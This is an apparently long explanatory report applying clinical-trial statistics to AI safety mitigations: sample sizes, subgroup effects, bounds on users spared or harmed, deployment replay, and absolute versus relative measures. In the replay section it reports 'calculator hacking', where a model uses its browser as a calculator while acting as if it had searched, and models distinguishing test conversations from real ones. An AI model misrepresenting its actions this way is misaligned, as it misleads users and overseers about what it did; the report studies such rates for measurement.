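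Any of these measures is nearly useless when calculated on the data used to fit the model. Chen and colleagues fitted 17 machine learning methods to a trial of aspirin in 19,435 stroke patients. One method, a T-learner built from random forests, had a c-for-benefit of 0.972 on the patients used to fit it and 0.491 on held-out patients. Its score against a constant prediction was −5.9 on held-out patients, which means its average error was almost seven times that of predicting the average effect for everyone. None of the methods performed reliably on held-out patients or on a second trial of 21,106 people. This doesn't prove that the methods can't work, because aspirin's average benefit was small and its effect may have varied little between patients.

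### How many users does a trial need?

Statisticians usually plan a trial to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means that it has an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the effect is as large as expected, and a 5% chance if there is no effect. With equal arms and one yes-or-no outcome per user, it needs

users per arm = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the risk without the mitigation and p₁ the risk with it. The 7.85 follows from the choice of 80% and 5%.

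On the invented platform where harm falls from 0.38% to 0.152%, the formula gives about 8,000 users per arm. If the baseline is 0.1% and the reduction is again 60%, it gives about 30,500. In both trials, we would expect about 30 harmed users in the arm without the mitigation and 12 in the arm with it. For a given relative reduction, a trial needs about the same number of harmed users at either baseline, so a rarer harm requires proportionally more users in total.

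Showing that the mitigation works better for one group than another takes far more. Let s be a group's share of users, and let R be its risk with the mitigation divided by its risk without it, so that a 60% reduction gives R = 0.4. To detect a difference in relative effect between groups A and B, the trial needs

users per arm = 7.85 × (V_A ÷ s_A + V_B ÷ s_B) ÷ (ln R_A − ln R_B)²

where V = 1/p₀ + 1/p₁ − 2 for each group.

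| Relative reductions to tell apart | Baseline risk in both groups | Group sizes | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.38% | 50% and 50% | 155,000 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.38% | 90% and 10% | 383,000 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.38% | 50% and 50% | 538,000 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.1% | 50% and 50% | 588,000 |

The trial in the top row needs about 19 times as many users as the one that only had to detect the overall 60% reduction. One reason is that the comparison combines the random errors of two estimates, each based on only some of the users. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) shows that, for a simple continuous outcome, this alone at least quadruples the required sample, even if the difference between groups is as big as the overall effect. The other reason is that the difference is usually smaller than the overall effect. Grading errors would increase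 all these numbers.

Differences in absolute effect can be easier to detect than differences in relative effect. In the first filter example, the trial would need about 3,000 users per arm to detect the overall effect, 14,100 to show that the absolute reduction is larger for high-risk users, and 28,400 to show that their relative reduction is smaller. So a trial may be large enough to show which users gain most in absolute terms but too small to show whether the relative effect varies.

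This problem is easy to overlook when planning a trial. The plan for a fertility trial with about 860 participants, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, provides 80% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50%. It also states that the trial can detect a ten-percentage-point difference between the effects in two groups of patients. If the groups are equal in size, the usual formula gives that comparison only about 29% power.

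### False findings and exaggerated effects

Suppose a mitigation works equally well for everyone, and an analyst tests whether its effect differs by each of 20 user characteristics, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Using a 0.25% significance threshold for each test lowers that chance to about 5%, but each test then needs about 90% more users to keep 80% power.

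Analysts also often test the effect in each group separately when they should test whether the effects differ. A result that is significant for teenagers and not for adults doesn't show a difference, because the trial may have included fewer adults who were harmed. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the main standard for reporting randomized trials, recommends directly testing the difference in effect between the groups. It cites a survey of 50 trial reports. Of the 35 that included subgroup analyses, only 42% tested for a difference.

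*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a trial in which the drug clomethiazole seemed to help patients with one severe type of stroke (odds ratio 0.62) but not the rest (1.15, with an interval that included no effect). The article argues that researchers should be able to explain both the benefit in one group and the possible harm in the other before starting another trial. The same test is useful for AI. If a filter seems to protect English speakers and harm Portuguese speakers, the developer should look for a reason for the harm, such as mistranslated crisis advice.

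Picking the group with the best result exaggerates the mitigation's effect in that group, even when the mitigation works. If the invented 400,000-user trial were divided into 20 equal groups and the true reduction were 2.8 per 1,000 in each, chance alone would make the reduction appear to be about 4.4 in the best group and about 1.2 in the worst. In a new trial, the same two groups would each show a reduction of 2.8 on average.

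Small trials exaggerate differences for a similar reason. When a test has only 29% power, as in the fertility trial, a difference usually reaches significance only if chance has inflated it. Significant differences are then about 1.85 times the true size on average.

The simplest remedy is to write down the groups, the outcome and the test before seeing any results. Medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require this for subgroups in drug trials. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that looking only at groups chosen in advance wastes information. They argue that with held-out data, researchers can search for unexpected differences without mistaking chance differences for real ones. A developer can test the groups it chose in advance and also search for other differences, if it reports which findings came from the search.

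Replication is the strongest check. If the effect doesn't really vary, a second trial has only a 2.5% chance of finding a significant difference in the same direction. Doctors may wait years for another trial, but an AI developer can often repeat a one-month trial on new users the next month.

### How often are published claims credible?

Selby and colleagues' 2025 review of 65 reports, covering 162 randomized trials, provides the best available evidence on how these methods perform in practice. The reviewers used an adapted checklist to rate each claim that effects varied. It asks, for example, whether the researchers tested only a few interactions and whether chance was an unlikely explanation.

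| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claims that effects varied | 23 | 31 |
| Claims rated credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

Overall, the reviewers rated 30 of the 54 claims credible. The gap between the methods is partly due to the checklist, which favors testing a single score with cutoffs chosen in advance. Also, most of the credible risk-modelling claims were only that absolute benefit varied with risk, which is almost mathematically certain when a treatment works. Two of the review's four authors had helped produce the PATH statement, which recommends risk modelling.

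Of the ten effect-modelling claims that researchers had tested on outside data, Selby and colleagues rated nine credible. They rated only one of the other 21 credible. However, they deliberately gave extra credit for successful validation, and researchers whose models failed may not have published, so these figures don't show that nine in ten effect models would pass such a test.

The review also found that untested effect models could contradict one another. Two teams analyzed the same trial of a blood thinner. One found that three patient characteristics changed the drug's effect, while the other, using four machine learning algorithms, found no variation in the effect. In another report, changing only an algorithm's random seed changed the result. The typical effect analysis considered 17 characteristics in about 2,300 patients, which is far too few patients to detect most such differences.

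Seven reports used both risk modelling and effect modelling, and effect modelling added something new in only one of them. In that report, an analysis of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the benefit depended strongly on a marker of inflammation that the risk model had left out. The drugs reduced deaths overall, but nearly half of the patients had low levels of the marker and could expect no benefit.

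## Can a trial show what the measure did for one particular user?

Suppose repeated trials confirm that the filter prevents 26 harms per 1,000 users with Ana's profile. Ana had the filter and received no harmful output, but the trials can't show whether the filter was the reason. About 95% of users like her would have received none without it, and she may have been one of them. A larger trial would make the estimate of 26 more precise, and defining the profile by more characteristics would make the group smaller, but the estimate would still describe a group.

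An average can also hide harm. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The trial's results would look the same whether the drug did nothing to anybody or saved 10% of patients and killed a different 10%.

### How many users did it spare, and how many did it harm?

Suppose a mitigation lowers the monthly risk of a harmful output from 20% to 8%. (These figures are invented, and high enough to keep the arithmetic easy.) Every user belongs in one of four cells, depending on what would happen to them with and without the mitigation:

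| | Harmed with it | Not harmed with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed without it | 8% − h | 12% + h | 20% |
| Not harmed without it | h | 80% − h | 80% |
| Total | 8% | 92% | 100% |

Here h is the share of users who would receive a harmful output only because of the mitigation. The trial measures the totals but not h. No cell can be negative, so h is between 0% and 8%. If h is 0%, the mitigation spared 12% of users and harmed nobody. If h is 8%, it spared all 20% who would otherwise have been harmed, and caused every harm in its own arm. The net benefit is 12 percentage points for any h in this range.

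For any two risks p₀ and p₁, the same reasoning gives these bounds:

share spared: from max(0, p₀ − p₁) to min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

share harmed by the mitigation: from max(0, p₁ − p₀) to min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Among 1,000 users like Ana, then, the filter spares between 26 and 47 and harms at most 21.

Over a month, a filter could harm some users even if it only blocks finished answers and so can't make a harmless answer dangerous. Someone who keeps getting refusals might rephrase a request until a worse answer gets through. If a developer could rule out such cases, h would be zero and the average effect would exactly equal the share of users spared. Mueller and Pearl call this condition monotonicity.

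The bounds also apply to a user who has already been harmed. Of every 100 users, 20 are harmed without the mitigation, and it would have spared between 12 and all 20 of them. The chance that it would have spared any given one of them is therefore between 60% and 100%, and the lower figure is the relative risk reduction. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) gives the general form of this bound. For Cleo, the user with Ana's profile who received a harmful output without the filter, the chance that the filter would have prevented it is at least 56%.

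Mueller and Pearl object on similar grounds to the usual number needed to treat, which in this example is 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 8.3. They argue that the word "prevent" refers to individual people, so the right figure is one divided by the share of people spared the harm, which could be from 5 to 8.3. Their objection doesn't apply to the more careful wording, "for one fewer to experience the harm", because that describes the net change.

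### What characteristics can add

Splitting users into groups can narrow the bounds. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the narrowest bounds that a trial's data allow. The analyst applies the formulas above within each group of similar users and then averages the results. Suppose the users in the example belong to two groups of equal size:

| | Risk without it | Risk with it | Spared | Harmed by it |
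|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 36% | 4% | 32% to 36% | 0% to 4% |
| Group B | 4% | 12% | 0% to 4% | 8% to 12% |
| All users | 20% | 8% | 16% to 20% | 4% to 8% |

The overall risks are the same as before, but now we know that the mitigation harmed at least 4% of users. The evidence comes from group B, where the mitigation did more harm than good on average.

Kallus found a real case of this in data on unemployed people in France. Moving them from private to public job counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. When the analysis ignored personal characteristics, the data were consistent with nobody losing out. Including those characteristics raised the lower bound on the share who lost out above zero, and its confidence limit was above zero too. In a randomized trial, a poor model of how the effect varies widens the bounds but doesn't invalidate them.

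Characteristics are much less useful for lowering the upper bound when harms are rare. In any group whose two risks add up to less than 100%, the mitigation could have harmed at most a share of users equal to the group's risk with the mitigation. Averaging these limits over the groups gives the overall risk with the mitigation, so the top of the range in the table is still 8%. The upper bound falls only if some users are almost certain to be harmed. In the earlier example, users who sent 5,000 messages had a 99.3% risk without a mitigation and 77.7% with it. Only 0.7% of them would have escaped harm without it, so it can have harmed at most 0.7%.

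Mueller and Pearl narrow the bounds differently, by adding data on what people choose for themselves. In their invented example, a drug raises survival from 21% to 49% among men in a trial. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug and 70% of those survive, so men who choose it and survive make up 49% of all men. Survival in the trial is also 49% when every man gets the drug, so the men who avoid it would all have died if they had taken it. But 70% of the avoiders survive without it, so the drug would kill these men, who are 21% of all men. By the same logic, it saves 49%. Women have the same trial results but make different choices, and the same calculation shows that the drug saves 28% of them and harms none.

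A developer could try to work out what a safety setting did for one user by comparing people who choose whether to switch it on with people in a trial that assigns it at random. This requires the two groups to be alike and to react to the setting in the same way. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider this highly implausible. They point to a two-part arthritis study, run under nearly identical rules, in which patients taking the same drug had different results in the two parts.

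### Should decisions depend on these quantities?

Mueller and Pearl think it matters how many people a treatment helps and how many it harms, even when the average effect is the same. Their best argument uses a drug that either does nothing or saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. Suppose it also relieves pain for a while. If it has no other effect, everyone in pain should take it. If it kills one patient in ten, many people would refuse it, though some in unbearable pain might accept the risk. Knowing that a treatment harms a large share of patients also gives researchers a reason to look for what distinguishes those patients. In another example, a drug would kill 21% of men. If doctors could identify those men and withhold the drug from them, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

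Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Among patients whom a doctor can't tell apart, choosing the treatment with the higher survival rate saves the most lives, so any rule that sometimes chooses differently saves fewer. In the earlier example of the men, a cautious doctor might give the drug only if it saves at least three times as many men as it kills. It saves 49% and kills 21%, so the doctor withholds it, and 21% of them survive instead of 49%. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) also concludes that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under such a rule.

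This is also a good reply to the painkiller example. A patient who can't tell which group they belong to has a 10% chance of dying with or without the drug, whichever story is true. If the patient would take the drug under one story and refuse it under the other, the reason can't be their own chance of survival.

Some people do care about who or what caused a harm. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss a Russian roulette example proposed by critics of counterfactual rules. One gun kills with a chance of 1 in 6 and the other with a chance of 1 in 7. A rule that gives only half credit for lives saved by the safer gun would lead someone to choose the more dangerous one, which is absurd. But Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can demand cash bail or release people without it. If a person's outcomes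 with and without bail are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12% who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge could reasonably put more weight on the 12%, because the state would have caused those arrests.

Comparing options in pairs can also lead to circular preferences when there are more than two. Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a hypothetical example in which tuberculosis patients can receive strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or no treatment. At least half do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to whatever helped at least as many patients as it harmed could keep cycling through the three options, as could a developer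 comparing three filters in pairs. Koch and colleagues accept that pairwise comparisons can produce such cycles, but show that preferences remain consistent if the decision-maker ranks complete descriptions of what would happen under every option.

Dawid and Senn seem to have the better argument about how to decide whether to launch a mitigation. A dangerous answer about medication is equally dangerous whichever version of the chatbot wrote it, and fewer such answers are better. In the two-group example, following their rule would also mean switching the mitigation off for group B, which would lower the overall risk from 8% to 4%. The share of users harmed by a mitigation is more useful for deciding what to investigate. If the lower bound on that share is above zero, some users are worse off, and the developer should find out why.

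A developer that wants to count caused harms more heavily may not need to know exactly how many there are. Watson and Beckers point out that an upper bound is often enough. In the first example, the mitigation at worst spared 20% of users and harmed 8%, so it would still be worth launching unless causing a harm is more than 2.5 times as bad as failing to prevent one. When harms are rare, this threshold is p₀ ÷ p₁, so a mitigation that cuts risk by 90% is worth launching unless causing a harm is more than ten times as bad. Dawid and Senn give an example in which the share of patients harmed is between 0% and 12%. Watson and Beckers note that even at 12%, the treatment helps more than three times as many patients as it harms, so the cautious doctor would use it too.

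### Replaying a conversation with both versions

AI developers can save a conversation up to the user's last message and have either version of the chatbot answer it as often as they like. This is close to going back in time to give a patient the other drug, which a doctor can't do.

OpenAI uses replay to predict how a new model will behave, and its forecasts for GPT-5.6 came from this method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced it in June. In July, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the details:

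1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, keep everything that came before each message, and discard everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
4. After the release, grade real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

Replay was tested on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, with identifying details removed, for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical prediction was about 15 or 6.7. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, while it classified nearly all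 traditional safety and capability tests as tests.

Replay's record is less impressive when compared with the simple forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the only model whose predictions OpenAI fixed before looking at the real rates, replay did no better than that forecast overall. It did better mainly where rates had changed a lot, in 8 of 11 such categories.

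The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the previous model would have predicted 11.

To find the cause of the prediction errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because what users wrote had not changed, any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay software and the real product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without these differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

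The method can't measure very rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to work for behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought to count. With about 700,000 responses, Williams and colleagues put that rate at roughly 0.003%, or one in 35,000, assuming their search finds anything that appears at least ten times. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear.

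A 1.5-fold error is large when measuring a mitigation, because it is as big as the effect of removing a third of all harm. Developers should therefore replay each version and compare the results, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, so that errors common to the replays tend to cancel.

### What a replay can and can't show about one person

A developer can learn much more about a single response from replay than from a trial. In Cleo's case, the developer could run the filter on the answer she received and see whether it gets blocked. If the mitigation were a newly trained model, a single replay would not give a definite result, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. The developer could still measure how often each model gives a harmful answer to her message. Suppose that in 1,000 replays the old model does so 400 times and the new one 30 times. The new model would then have had about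 a 3% chance of giving her a harmful answer at that point. OpenAI's method generates one response per message, so this measurement would take extra runs.

Watson and Beckers' approach treats the two versions' results as independent if only chance affects them once the message is fixed. The chance that the old model fails and the new one doesn't is then 0.40 × 0.97, or about 39%. The chance of the reverse is 0.60 × 0.03, or about 2%. Luck alone can produce harms that this approach counts as caused by the new model. If a developer replaced a model that fails 10% of the time with an identical copy, the copy would appear to spare 9% of users and harm another 9%.

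Replay can't show how Cleo would have reacted to a better answer. Her next message was a reply to the old one. She might instead have called a friend, or asked again in different words and received a worse answer. So a 3% failure rate on one message doesn't mean she would have got through the month unharmed. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several turns of conversation. But those experiments concerned overall rates, and a simulation can get the average right without predicting what one person would do.

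Simulating software is more promising. OpenAI had a second AI model imitate a coding agent's tools. When that model had the original code and records of past tool use, a third model trying to tell the real run from the simulated one did no better than guessing. Nobody has comparable records of what a distressed person would have done after a different answer.

Replay shows that an answer was dangerous, but it cannot measure harm to the person, because it does not show whether Cleo believed the answer, acted on it or was hurt.

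### A proposal for combining replay and randomization

A randomized trial can't show both outcomes for the same message. Replay can, but it doesn't capture users' reactions as a trial does, so a developer could learn more by using both methods. The proposal below uses invented numbers, and no developer appears to have published a trial of this kind.

Suppose a trial of a newly trained model finds 10 harmful outputs per 1,000 users in the control arm and 6 in the mitigation arm. The developer then replays every message from the control arm, which the mitigation can't have influenced, with both the old and new models. The old model again produces 10 harmful outputs per 1,000 users, which suggests that the replay is realistic, and the new model produces 4.

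The mitigation prevents 6 harmful outputs per 1,000 users when the messages are replayed unchanged, but it prevented only 4 in the trial. If the gap is larger than chance and replay error can explain, it comes from changes in how conversations developed. Perhaps some users met more refusals and kept pushing until they got a harmful answer. In that case, the developer would know to work on what happens after a refusal, which it could not have learned from either method alone.

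Replay could also improve the estimate for each user. Before the trial, the developer would replay each person's messages from the previous month with and without the mitigation, and calculate how much the mitigation would have reduced harmful outputs. Because this score is based on what the person wrote, it may predict their benefit better than their age or number of messages. The developer would still have to check the score against the trial's results.

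In the best case, replaying users' messages through both versions would also narrow the bounds on how many users the mitigation harmed. If the old version nearly always fails on certain messages and the new one almost never does, it is fairly clear which users were spared a bad answer. But replaying cannot identify the users who benefited if both versions fail at random on every message.

The developer would have to link replayed conversations to accounts, at least temporarily, whereas OpenAI removed account identifiers before its simulations. Users should have to agree to the linking separately, particularly if the messages are about their health.

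## Does the absolute or the relative figure carry over better to other deployments?

A trial measures what a mitigation did on one service during one period. A company that builds a tutoring app on the same model has different users, and the developer will have different users next year. They can't run a new trial every time, so they often have to use a figure from the original trial to estimate the mitigation's effect on their own users.

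The invented filter from the start of this report cut harm from 10 to 4 per 1,000 users, a 60% reduction. Suppose that a harmful output reaches 2 in 1,000 users of the tutoring app each month, and 50 in 1,000 users of an app for people in crisis. The absolute figure, 6 fewer per 1,000, can't be right for the tutoring app, where only 2 per 1,000 are harmed, and it is probably much too low for the crisis app. The relative figure gives 1.2 fewer per 1,000 on the tutoring app and 30 fewer on the crisis app. Both results are at least possible, and a reader needs only each app's baseline risk to calculate them. This ease of transfer is the main attraction of relative measures, but it depends on the relative reduction being about the same everywhere.

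### How constant are relative effects in medicine?

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, which in medicine have often tested the same treatment in different populations. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, examined 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. They used I², a statistic that estimates the share of variation between trials' results that comes from real differences rather than chance. I² was more than one percentage point higher for absolute differences than for ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and more than one point lower in only 10% to 15%. Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015), in *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis*, found the same pattern in 3,873 meta-analyses.

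Relative effects seem to vary less than absolute ones, though the evidence is weaker than the number of meta-analyses suggests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the objection that statistical tests would reject a constant difference more often than a constant odds ratio anyway. I² is also unreliable with few trials, and Rhodes and colleagues cite a count in which almost three-quarters of Cochrane's meta-analyses had five or fewer. Zhao and colleagues detected no variation in the ratios in about 56% of the meta-analyses, but with so few trials they could easily have missed some.

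The relative reduction varies less than the absolute one, but even a small side effect can make it depend on risk. Kent and colleagues imagine a treatment that prevents a quarter of bad outcomes but causes two serious adverse events per 1,000 patients each year. Over five years, the risk for high-risk patients falls from 20% to 16%, a relative reduction of a fifth. For everyone else it stays at 4%, because the treatment causes as many bad outcomes as it prevents. The overall reduction in the trial would be 12.5%, which is wrong for both groups.

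Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, object that no theory supports a constant relative risk. They propose a curve in which the absolute benefit is largest for patients at moderate risk. This is a hypothesis, but it could well be true of some mitigations. For example, a safety prompt might do little for people at low risk and also fail in the most desperate conversations.

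The little evidence from AI suggests that relative figures carry over poorly. OpenAI reported percentage reductions for its October 2025 update that differed widely between live traffic and difficult test conversations, so a figure from either setting would have been badly wrong for the other.

### The dispute over odds ratios

Some researchers think medicine has been using the wrong relative measure. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, want to replace the risk ratio (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) with the odds ratio. They show that if the odds ratio is constant, the risk ratio moves toward 1 as the outcome becomes more common. They also report that odds ratios had no association with how common the outcome was across 140,620 Cochrane trials. A reader would then calculate the risk with treatment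 from the odds ratio (OR) and the local baseline risk p₀:

p₁ = OR × p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

The choice can make a practical difference. In one of their examples, a meta-analysis of a prostate cancer treatment gave an odds ratio of 0.64 and a risk ratio of 0.75 for death from the cancer. For patients with a 5% baseline risk, the number needed to treat is 58 according to the odds ratio and 80 according to the risk ratio. (Doi and colleagues give the baseline as 10%, but their figures fit 5%.)

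Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR “portable” in meta-analysis?*, reply that Doi and colleagues pooled trials of completely different treatments, which could hide a relationship that exists for each treatment. Xiao, Chen and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline risk within each of 40,243 meta-analyses. In nearly half, the correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5. It was usually negative, so odds ratios tended to be lower where the baseline risk was higher.

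Some of this is probably chance. Xiao and colleagues included meta-analyses with only three trials, and three unrelated pairs of numbers will have a rank correlation stronger than 0.5 a third of the time. Chance also makes negative correlations more likely, because an unlucky control group both raises the apparent baseline and lowers the odds ratio. But Doi and colleagues' pooled analysis doesn't show that odds ratios are constant either.

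In a second reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) accuse Doi and colleagues of circular reasoning for assuming a constant odds ratio and then showing that the risk ratio would vary. This seems right, because assuming a constant risk ratio would likewise make the odds ratio vary. After examining 20,198 meta-analyses, Xiao and colleagues conclude that neither measure carries over universally and recommend reporting how the effect changes with baseline risk.

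*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats Doi and colleagues' argument for odds ratios, which is that one risk ratio can't hold at every baseline because risks can't exceed 100%. For example, a drug that doubles the risk for most people can't double it for someone whose risk is already 60%. But this is hardly an objection to using risk ratios for a mitigation that works, because a ratio below 1 never produces an impossible risk.

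Even in a trial with no mistakes, the odds ratio for a whole population isn't an average of the odds ratios for its parts, so a published odds ratio may not apply to any group of users. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a drug's odds ratio is about 0.17 for women and 0.17 for everyone else, but 0.26 for the whole population.

As with Ana and Ben, the choice between the two ratios makes little difference when harm is rare but can matter a lot when it is common. Suppose a trial finds that a mitigation cuts users' risk from 5% to 2%, which is a risk ratio of 0.4 and an odds ratio of 0.39. For heavy users with a 60% baseline, applying the risk ratio gives a 24% risk with the mitigation, while applying the odds ratio gives 37%. A developer that counts users who receive at least one sycophantic answer a month might well face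 baselines that high.

### Counting the harmed or the unharmed

A relative measure can compare the people who suffer the harm or the people who escape it, and the choice matters more than it may seem. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with data on blood pressure treatment and strokes over five years:

| Patients | Risk without treatment | Risk with it | Ratio of stroke risks | Ratio of chances of no stroke |
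|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly raised blood pressure | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.6 | 1.01 |
| Moderately raised | 20% | 12% | 0.6 | 1.10 |

The treatment multiplies the chance of a stroke by 0.6 in both groups. But it raises the chance of escaping one by about 1% in the first group and 10% in the second. If a treatment multiplies the risk of harm by R and the chance of no harm by S, then p₁ = R × p₀ and 1 − p₁ = S × (1 − p₀), which together give

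p₀ = (1 − S) ÷ (R − S)

If R = 0.6 and S = 1.10, the baseline risk must be 20%. So unless the treatment does nothing, the two ratios can't both stay constant when baseline risks differ, and anyone who applies a relative effect to a new population has to choose which ratio to hold constant.

In 1958, Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed that if an intervention prevents harm, researchers should compare the people who are harmed, and if it causes harm, the people who are not. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) notes that researchers in fields including entomology, philosophy and computer science have since rediscovered the idea independently.

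In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) explain why the rule might work. Suppose penicillin prevents rheumatic fever only in patients whose throat infection comes from a susceptible strain of bacteria. If that strain is equally common in two populations, penicillin will prevent the same share of fevers in both, however many there would have been without it. Penicillin can also cause a severe allergic reaction in people with certain genes, but only if they wouldn't have had one without it. If those genes are equally common in both populations, then among people who wouldn't have had a reaction without penicillin, the share who still escape one when they take it will be the same in both.

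The argument depends on two strong assumptions. The intervention must work in only one direction, so that it never causes the harm it is meant to prevent, and whatever makes it work in a person must be unrelated to their baseline risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues admit that both assumptions can fail. For example, a general tendency to allergic reactions raises both a person's baseline risk and their risk from penicillin.

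The choice of figure can affect whether a patient has reason to refuse a vaccine because of its side effects. An Israeli study found that a COVID-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. If this ratio holds for a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, vaccination raises the risk to 3.2%, which might be a reason to refuse. But the same study implies that the vaccine multiplies the chance of avoiding myocarditis by 0.999973. If that ratio holds instead, the patient's risk rises only to about 1.003%, which is little reason to refuse.

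Over-refusal probably behaves the same way. Suppose a filter blocks 2% of the harmless requests that a chatbot would otherwise answer. On a service that already refuses 1% of harmless requests, refusals almost triple, to 2.98%. On a stricter service that already refuses 10%, they rise to only 11.8%, whereas assuming they would triple again gives a prediction of about 30%. Huitfeldt and colleagues mention an older rule of thumb that benefits should be carried over in relative terms and harms in absolute terms, which gives nearly the right answer when side effects are rare.

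Part of their argument doesn't apply to software. They suggest that genes that make people react badly to penicillin are common enough to matter because our ancestors never took it, so natural selection didn't remove those genes. Chatbots have no such history, but engineers know what they built a filter to do, which seems a better reason than a guess about evolution to expect a particular measure to be stable.

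### What the mechanism implies for a mitigation

A filter that catches a fixed share of harmful outputs, whoever receives them, fits Sheps's rule. If it catches 60% on one service, it should catch 60% on another, whatever the baseline. (The share of users who receive at least one harmful output may still fall by less where people use the service heavily.)

Other mitigations could have a constant absolute effect. Suppose a faulty update gives 3 in every 1,000 users a dangerous answer, in addition to any other harms. Fixing it prevents about 3 harms per 1,000 users on every service that received the update. That is a 60% reduction on a service where 5 in 1,000 users would be harmed without the fix, and about 6% where 53 in 1,000 would be.

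Neither figure carries over if the filter fails on hard cases and the new service has more of them. Suppose a filter catches 80% of obvious harmful outputs but only 10% of subtle ones. Here are two invented services with the same baseline:

| | Obvious harms per 1,000 users | Subtle harms per 1,000 users | Prevented | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original service | 8 | 2 | 6.6 | 66% |
| New service | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | 24% |

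Both the relative and the absolute figure from the original trial are nearly three times too high for the new service, and knowing its baseline risk doesn't help. Knowing the mix of harms does, because the filter's success rate for each type is the same on both services:

overall relative reduction = sum over types of (share of baseline harm × relative reduction for that type)

The same formula works for groups of users, such as speakers of different languages, with each group weighted by its share of the harm, not its share of the users. *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures* (2024) examines how to estimate the absolute effect in a new population when relative effects within groups carry over.

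Colnet and colleagues favor the absolute difference because it generally requires adjusting for fewer characteristics. To carry it over, an analyst weights each group's absolute reduction by the group's share of users in the new population. The analyst therefore has to adjust only for characteristics that change the absolute effect and are more or less common in that population. A ratio generally also requires adjusting for characteristics that affect only the baseline risk. In one of their simulations, six characteristics influenced the outcome, and four of these differed between the two populations. Carrying over the absolute difference required data on two of those four, while the ratios required data on all four.

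The advantage disappears when the absolute effect depends on the baseline, as Colnet and colleagues show with Russian roulette. The gun kills one player in six, but it adds no deaths among players who would have died of something else during the study. If 30% of people would have died anyway, the game raises the death rate by 11.7 percentage points (a sixth of 70%) instead of 16.7, but the chance of survival still falls by a sixth, as it does in every population.

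A safety filter works in the opposite way to this game, since it can prevent only harms that would otherwise have happened. Its absolute effect therefore depends on everything that affects the baseline risk, and Colnet and colleagues' result gives little reason to prefer the absolute figure for a typical filter. The tutoring company can measure its baseline directly by grading a sample of its own outputs, so it doesn't need to know all the reasons why its users' risk is low.

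### The philosophers' exchange

Philosophers of science have also debated absolute and relative measures. In *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures* (2017), Jan Sprenger and Jacob Stegenga argue that relative measures lead people to overestimate how well treatments work, and that absolute measures are better for making decisions and for measuring causal strength. Carl Hoefer and Alexander Krauss replied in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research* (2021) that researchers should report both.

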